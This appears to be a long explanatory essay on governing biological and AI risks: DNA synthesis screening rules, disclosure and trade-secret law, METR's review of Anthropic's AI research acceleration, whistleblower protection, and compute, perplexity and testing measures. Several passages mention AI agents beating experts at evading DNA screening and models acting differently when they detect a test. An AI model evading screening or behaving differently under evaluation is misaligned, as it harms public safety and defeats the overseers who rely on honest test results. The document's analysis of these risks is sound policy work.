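A scientist who wants a gene can now send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post, or print the DNA on a benchtop machine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders by comparing them with known sequences from dangerous germs and toxins and by checking who the customer is. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and the industry wrote its own standards. In 2024, buying from suppliers that screen became a condition of federal research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. President Trump's May 2025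 executive order required officials to revise or replace that framework.

The new DNA screening policy appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Federally funded researchers must buy DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must keep records for at least eight years, and flagged orders go to authorities such as the FBI. NIST will also test whether the software and the suppliers can be fooled, whereas the older framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances.

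DNA has four letters, so the number of possible sequences of 50 is:

4^50 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

An exact match with a dangerous virus is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone still has to review it, because the sequence may come from a harmless relative that shares it. A shorter minimum length would produce more false alarms. But 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomes the policy, warns that someone could buy shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. Gronvall adds that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, and that there are other ways to alter a germ.

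AI also makes it harder for screening software to detect hazardous sequences by their resemblance to known ones. Chan and colleagues cite an AI system that designed working enzymes that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones. Those enzymes were harmless, but a toxin redesigned this way might keep its effect and no longer match the database. AI agents have also beaten the median human expert on a test of evading screening. NIST will have to test for a sequence's function as well as its resemblance to known sequences, but the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

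The policy still doesn't cover privately funded buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a supplier serving only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen would benefit if their cheaper rivals had to do the same, which doesn't make the law a bad idea. However, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts regulatory capture among the risks.

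A bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would apply gene synthesis screening to every supplier selling to American customers and would include audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Congress has not passed a screening law, and pending bills will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027.

### Which risks each control misses

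| Question | Select Agent Program | Gain-of-function policy of July 2026 | DNA screening policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is watched? | Listed germs and toxins, and the people with access | Experiments that could make any agent more dangerous | Orders for DNA and the use of new benchtop machines |
| Who checks? | Federal inspectors and the FBI | The scientist, a university committee and a federal board | Suppliers, with software that NIST tests |
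| Who sees the findings? | Officials, with yearly totals for the public | The university and officials, with a yearly public report | Suppliers and law enforcement |
| Who can order a stop? | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | The agency that pays, for work it funds | The supplier can refuse an order |
| What does a breach cost? | Fines, loss of registration or prison | Loss of grants for up to five years | The same, for buyers with federal money |

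Control by list is the easiest to enforce because it depends only on whether a laboratory has a listed agent, such as anthrax, and not on who funds the work. It misses unlisted germs, including mild ones that scientists have made dangerous. It is also weak against trusted insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial. A criminal records check would probably have cleared him, which is one reason the programme now requires continuing assessments of staff who handle the most dangerous agents.

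Rules about types of experiment can cover work on a mild germ before it becomes dangerous, but only if someone foresees that result. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile added a single gene to mousepox, a virus harmless to people. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. A reviewer might well have approved the proposal. The 2026 policy partly allows for surprises by requiring scientists to stop and report within 24 hours if their work may have crossed the policy's threshold. It does not protect against someone who steals or grows a natural germ without changing it.

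The government can introduce funding conditions quickly, and they have a strong influence on universities, which can't easily do without federal grants. Universities must now also report potentially dangerous work that they do with other money. But a company without grants could legally repeat the ferret experiment. It would have to register, because the more dangerous forms of bird flu are on the select agent list, but the July ban would not apply to it. The policy only "strongly encourage[s]" such companies to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal money.

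The White House acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research will require a further law. The May 2025 order had asked for proposals within 180 days on research without federal funding. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) called this a necessary step. In July 2026, the administration promised only that a working group would explore the options.

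## Commercial secrecy and public accountability compared

The Federal Select Agent Program publishes the number of laboratory releases reported each year, but not the names of the laboratories. Officials can follow up each case, but the public can see only whether the total is rising. Every system of oversight divides information between officials and the public in some way like this. Deciding what to make public is hardest when a company's secrets are also the best evidence of whether it is safe. In November 2026, outside evaluators published a finding about Anthropic's research, but not most of the evidence behind it.

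### Who sees what

The table shows what the rules allow each group to see, but information sometimes spreads further in practice. News agencies, for example, regularly obtain the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran.

| | Inspectors | Regulator | Other governments | Legislature | Competitors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Material accounts, samples and agreed parts of plants | The national authority sees its own country's declarations | The Board sees reports of problems | No routine access | No access | Overall yearly conclusions |
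| NRC | Anything at the plant | The same agency | Public documents | Yearly reports on serious events, and documents on demand | Public documents | Most licensing and inspection papers, without trade secrets and security details |
| INPO | Operations, records and staff | The NRC can read the evaluations | No routine access | No routine access | Their staff join the visits and their chief executives hear the ratings | No reports or ratings |
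| OPCW | Agreed parts of a plant and its records | The national authority sees declarations and escorts inspectors | Declarations and general results | No routine access | No access | Yearly totals |
| SB 53 | No inspectors | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Federal officials, if California passes reports on | A yearly summary, and reports if officials pass them on | Published documents | Frameworks and release reports, with redactions |
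| EU AI Office | The model and its code, if the Commission orders an evaluation | Model reports, incident reports and documents on demand | National authorities that need the information | No routine access | Published documents, plus technical details for firms that build on a model | Training-data summaries and some summaries of safety documents |

Of the six regimes, INPO shares the most information between companies and the least with the public. Its members can share this much because most of them don't compete for customers. Inspectors from the two international inspectorates see a great deal but keep it from rival firms, and the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex sets out detailed rules for this. Only California has no inspectors, so people outside the company may never see what a developer removes from a document.

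### Who decides what to remove

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve the redactions. The Attorney General could demand the full text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to open one.

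A company that wants to keep part of a licensing document secret from the public must give the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a sworn statement explaining why, along with a version that the public can read. NRC staff have the full document and decide whether the explanation is good enough. This takes staff time, but it means someone outside the company has checked the reason for secrecy against the withheld material.

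### Freedom-of-information law

The public may not be able to get a document even when a federal agency holds it. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but one exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from a person or company. From 1974, courts generally treated commercial information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future.

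In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, founded by Ralph Nader, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on safety-related events at nuclear plants. INPO had given the NRC these reports voluntarily, on condition that it not release them without permission. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 7–4 that information provided voluntarily is confidential if its owner would not customarily release it to the public. The ruling protected the reports even though the NRC could have compelled INPO to hand them over. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, preferring to keep the older test.

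The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much money individual shops received through the federal food stamp programme. By six votes to three, the Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The government no longer had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

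If a journalist asked CAISI for everything it has on the imaginary company's model, the documents the company lent voluntarily would almost certainly be exempt from disclosure. CAISI's own measurements are less clearly exempt, because the exemption covers only information an agency obtained from someone else. Officials could still withhold measurements that revealed the company's information, or classify them for national security.

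Under both rulings, if AI companies routinely keep their safety tests private, that practice helps make the tests legally confidential. The exemption doesn't require officials to weigh the company's interest against the public's interest in safety. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record before withholding it, but courts have disagreed about what this requires for commercial information.

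The judges in *Critical Mass* worried that companies would volunteer less information if the government published what they gave it. That concern applies directly to CAISI, which can't compel anyone to cooperate, but much less to an agency that can demand documents and penalise refusal.

### Constitutional challenges to disclosure laws

A company can also challenge a disclosure law itself, for example by arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but less tolerant of laws that require them to give opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. SB 53 requires AI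 developers to disclose facts, such as a model's release date, but also assessments of catastrophic risk, which contain a good deal of opinion.

The other argument is that forced publication of a trade secret takes private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a pesticide company's secret test data were property. The government might owe compensation if it had promised to keep the data confidential and then disclosed them, but not if the company had submitted them knowing the law allowed disclosure. In 2002, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. These cases suggest that a law is more likely to survive such a challenge if it announces any disclosure in advance and gives officials the secret without publishing it.

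xAI used both arguments on 29 December 2025, when it sued California over AB 2013. This law, which took effect three days later, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers such things as the sources of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material and how the developer cleaned them. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. xAI argued that competitors could learn from the summaries how it builds its models, and that the law was too vague about how much detail it required.

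In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge to it continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it had described its secrets only in general terms. The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. Companies in such cases commonly face the same difficulty, because they have to say enough about a secret to convince a judge that it exists. They can give courts the details under seal, but a company that offers only hypothetical examples will probably struggle.

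### What METR saw at Anthropic

Instead of publishing its secrets, a company can let outsiders see them and publish their own conclusions. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed test of this approach so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access instead.

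METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort was equal to about two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks:

2.5 people × 11 weeks × 5 days ≈ 138 working days

METR's staff held about 15 interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave them free use of its models. They saw data on the main stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

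Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
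| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. A reader with only the index could reasonably doubt that the pace had doubled. The low figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

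METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. The terms of the assessment let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Brinsa quotes METR as conceding that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

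One gap concerns the most important question for policy, which is whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out the implications from the public figures. Her argument starts from the idea that better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power. To double overall progress, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in their labour has to be the square of that:

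2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra then extrapolates to superintelligence within about a year if the gains compound, though she calls this naive. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. Her result depends heavily on how soon experiments become the limiting factor, which the missing analysis might have helped her judge.

### The August risk report and the threshold

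The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the figure in its research threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

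The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of METR's estimates. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, despite METR's doubts about the early warning threshold.

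This omission is a better reason to criticise Anthropic than the redactions in METR's own report. The redactions may have protected real secrets, but it is hard to see what a competitor could have gained from a sentence admitting that the factor might be above two. Readers of the public version got the reassuring part of an uncertain judgement, and they learned the rest only because METR had seen the private version.

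In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that it already had, and Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing four days later. Securities law may have helped prompt this disclosure, since misleading investors can bring heavy liability. Anthropic could have disputed that METR's figure met its definition, but it did not. Its threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR used a slightly different baseline, comparing the present with a period in which Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow.

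Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its control over publication to suppress criticism. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the company relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto all of it, but the company removed nothing. Still, evaluators worried about future access could soften their wording before any veto, and METR admitted that this worry had influenced its Hugging Face report.

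### Parliament's request for the full report

On 27 November 2026, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

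The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that there is a gap in Anthropic's explanation. If the danger is that rivals will learn how to go faster, it matters whether a committee would leak, and White's letter didn't address that. She could have cited a precedent from 2018, when another Commons committee compelled a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and then published them. MPs also have little training in judging such material. They could instead appoint a few cleared specialists to read the report at Anthropic's office and answer the committee's questions.

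Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full report. Congress has much more power over a company based in San Francisco than the House of Commons does. Foreign governments still largely depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's government-backed testers, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

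### Whether the reasons for secrecy hold

The case for secrecy is that thieves could steal the information, criminals or hostile states could misuse it, and competitors could profit from it. Each of these claims needs to be assessed separately for disclosure to a single inspector and for disclosure to the public.

Sharing a secret with an inspector gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case. These were near-misses at a small nonprofit, and a foreign intelligence service would try harder. The usual remedy is to leave the secret with its owner. Chemical weapons inspectors leave with erased hard drives, and an AI evaluator can work on the developer's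 own computers.

Theft is hardly a separate objection to publishing information, because public information doesn't need to be stolen. If a model is dangerous, its weights should clearly stay secret, as should a detailed description of how the company guards them, but a finding that research has doubled in speed doesn't help anyone break in.

The risk that disclosed information will be misused depends on how specific it is. The public can learn that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon without learning which questions the novices asked. The full transcripts might serve as instructions for making one, but a vetted inspector needs them, because otherwise the inspector can check only the company's summary. Giving one inspector access carries a small risk, although Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, was also a trusted insider.

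Anthropic's redactions rest on the remaining claim, about competition. The commercial argument is that the company would lose money if rivals learned its methods. The safety argument is that rivals would build dangerous systems sooner, which would harm everyone. The safety argument deserves to be taken seriously, because knowing which experiments worked could save a competitor months, and Anthropic's chief executive wants the whole industry to slow down. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

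These commercial concerns do not justify keeping the evidence from an inspector who has no ties to a competitor. The inspector might later take a job with one, but a contract can impose a waiting period. The argument against publication is strong for training methods and much weaker for broad figures such as the share of research done by AI. Some secrets also lose their value as rivals make the same discoveries, so a company could release them after a fixed delay. Information released a year late would be of limited use to legislators, though, if the pace of research really is doubling.

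Giving the evidence only to inspectors also has a serious weakness. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on experts' opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm. Nuclear inspectors can work largely in confidence because outsiders know what a significant quantity of nuclear material is and how the accounts work. METR's judgement may be excellent, but other researchers can't find its mistakes without seeing the evidence. Publishing more of the method would address part of this objection, even if the data stayed secret.

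### Whistleblowers as a second channel

Employees may know what an AI company has left out of the information it gives evaluators, who usually see only what the company agrees to show. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1987 after a tip about operators sleeping on duty, and the West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector. Under California's SB 53, employees are one of the few independent sources of information about AI developers.

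SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

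The main criticism is that these protections cover too few people. They apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also covered some contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In the imaginary company, a member of the biological testing team would be covered in June, but an engineer who used the model for programming and heard about the result over lunch probably would not be.

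An older California law protects employees in general if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, so "illusion" is too strong. The gap is for people outside the risk teams who see something dangerous but legal. This matters greatly in AI because few of the practices that worry researchers are illegal.

Since 2016, US law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That protection would not cover an Anthropic employee who sent the redacted evidence to Byrne's committee, because Byrne is not an American official and withholding the evidence from him is not known to be illegal.

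Whistleblower protection is broader in the European Union. Since August 2026, its rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. The rules also protect people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as imminent public danger. Like California's Act, though, they largely protect only people who report a breach of the law.

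Legal protection can't remove every reason to stay silent. Departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned, until press reports in May 2024 led OpenAI to change the policy. Employees who hold shares also lose money if a warning damages the company. An employee who does speak up may be wrong, or know only one part of a large project, so officials need somebody who can check the claim. California's Attorney General can investigate a tip under his general powers, but SB 53 gives him no technical inspectors.

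## What can be measured and inspected in AI development

Before a state sends technical inspectors to an AI company, it has to decide what they should measure. Nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium, and chemical inspectors compare a plant's purchases with its sales and remaining stock. The usual proposal for AI is to count the advanced chips used to train models. From a company's stock of chips, inspectors could estimate roughly how large a training run it could carry out, but they would learn very little about what its models can do.

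### Chips compared with plutonium and chemicals

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item that the main nuclear exporters control. The world had fewer than two dozen factories for advanced chips in 2023, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Inspectors who started at these factories could in principle record almost every new advanced chip. By comparison, the OPCW had 631 sites liable to inspection in 2024 for scheduled chemicals alone.

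| | Plutonium | Scheduled chemicals | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply it? | States with reactors and reprocessing plants | Hundreds of chemical plants | A few companies | Anyone with a copy |
| What can outsiders detect? | Radiation and traces in samples | Traces in samples | The heat and electricity use of a large data centre | Almost nothing |
| How do inspectors count it? | By weight, with an error of about 1% in bulk plants | By weight, against company records | One by one | They can't count hidden copies |
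| How does someone get more? | By running a reactor and reprocessing its fuel | By making it from other chemicals | By buying or smuggling it | By copying a file |

Nobody has agreed on a "significant quantity" of chips, but a rough one follows from the imaginary training run. At 10^15 operations a second and 30% use, the number of chips needed to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a year is:

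one chip for one year = 10^15 × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP

10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^21) ≈ 10,600 chips

Hiding 10,600 chips and their power supply is much harder than hiding 8 kg of plutonium. However, a single chip isn't radioactive, so customs officers have no equivalent of a radiation detector to find it. If an agency tracked five million chips and lost track of 1% of them, whoever had the missing 50,000 could reach the threshold in about 11 weeks. Chips are separate objects that manufacturers can number, so the agency would avoid the measurement errors of a reprocessing plant. Its losses would come from smuggling and false resale records instead.

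### Which monitoring methods work

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The table gives some examples.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, visits to data centres, export controls |
| Needs engineering work | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, location checks by signal timing |
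| Still research | Tamper-resistant counters inside chips, proof of what a training run did, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only if several governments approve |

The methods that work now give a rough picture. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster of chips but can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and Ansari found no published figures on how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to fool it. Even that would produce many false alarms if secret runs were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs and that the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds:

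100 × 95% = 95 real runs flagged

9,900 × 5% = 495 innocent jobs flagged

Only about one alarm in six would be real, so inspectors would still have to visit or ask for records.

Location checks are nearly ready. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away:

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

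Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The network could expose smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show what any chip was computing.

Methods that would let an inspector verify a training run are still being researched. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's software can access them. In one proposed method, called proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, and an inspector repeats a randomly chosen stretch of the run to check whether it produces the next copy. No secure and efficient version of this method exists yet.

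Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop built-in counters, and another four years before enough data centres have the new chips. If work began now, enough data centres would have them between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by which time more countries may be able to make advanced chips. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering instead of chips that nobody can tamper with. This less demanding goal seems more realistic, and IAEA seals meet the same standard.

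### Why a compute threshold ages

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers to watch, and developers report the figure themselves. But better algorithms and data let them reach the same capability with less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor g every year, a capability that now takes C operations drops below a threshold T after:

t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(g) years

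If a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP today and the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after 2.1 years a developer could reach that capability without crossing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A factor of 3 is reasonable for the years before AI did much of the research.

A current value of g has to be inferred. Epoch AI estimates software progress by combining the trend in model capabilities with data on training compute, which separates the effect of better methods from that of more chips. It also found that the best scores on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, so a figure based on older models is probably too low. METR's more recent estimate is that Anthropic's progress has doubled again, and Cotra reasoned that this would require software to improve two to three times as fast. Because the gains compound, g would rise from 3 to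 between 3² and 3³:

g = 9: ln(10) ÷ ln(9) ≈ 1.0 year

g = 27: ln(10) ÷ ln(27) ≈ 0.7 years, or about 8 months

METR studied one company, and the pace may not last. Still, about one year is a better planning assumption today than two.

A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up. At g = 9, it would have to fall from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 within a year. A run of that size would cost roughly $21 million at the earlier price per chip-hour. Many more companies could afford that, and most of their models might be harmless. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. That is sensible, but the panel would need the power to act within months. The European Commission can already update its threshold without new legislation.

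Developers can also make models more capable without a large training run, either by training a small model on a large one's answers or by letting a finished model use more computing power on each question. No single threshold for training compute covers both methods.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how good the model is instead of how much compute went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how badly real text surprises a model after the first stage of training. That stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

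log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Lower values are better. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and OpenAI's best recent models below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 typically gives the right next piece of text a probability of 37%, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47%. Despite this modest difference, a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

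Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that neither man said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

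The proposal does address the ageing problem. Better pretraining algorithms lower a model's perplexity, so a developer couldn't use them to avoid the limit, as it could with a compute threshold. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own curve and three objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out first that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. His figures for OpenAI's models, on a capability index that Anthropic uses, show how much this matters:

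| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the number by changing how it organises training or formats the test. A limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

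The first objection is strong, but it doesn't make a limit useless. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If this also held for the leading companies, a limit could slow progress by up to half. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

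Companies' figures aren't comparable yet either. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose that two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total surprise of 130, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 200:

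130 ÷ 130 = 1.00

130 ÷ 200 = 0.65

The second model looks far more advanced but isn't. Dividing by the length of the text instead would remove much of the distortion. Taylor and McCoy have developed a benchmark that adjusts for tokens.

Pachocki and Kaplan both want several measures, so they disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would add overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the degree to which AI speeds up AI research. But the companies would still be measuring themselves. Officials could measure a model's perplexity on a secret text if the law gave them access to the model before reinforcement learning. Pachocki might not object, because according to The Rundown AI, he called in September for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

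### Why a test result is weaker than a weight

To inspect a model, inspectors first confirm that it is the same one the company uses, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. They need a version that does not refuse requests, the tools that users or staff would give it, and enough time and computing power to find out what it can do. Then they set it tasks, score the results and read the records of how it worked. CAISI already does some of this when developers agree.

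An AI model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas inspecting plutonium doesn't change its mass. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and current auditing methods to work less well. A model can also perform poorly because the testers prompted it badly, and a skilled user with better tools might get more out of it a month later.

Sampling adds a further limit. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 1% of cases. The chance that 300 independent tests all miss it is:

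0.99^300 ≈ 5%

If a model gives no dangerous responses in 300 tests, that is good evidence only that its rate of dangerous responses is below about 1%. A model that handles a million requests a day could still give up to 10,000 dangerous responses daily. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no honest score can go much above 93% and the test no longer separates the best models. There is also no agreed limit on how much help a model can give with a weapon, comparable to the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium. Test results can still justify stronger safeguards or a delay, but they are much less suitable for proving that a model is safe.

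### What stays hard to see

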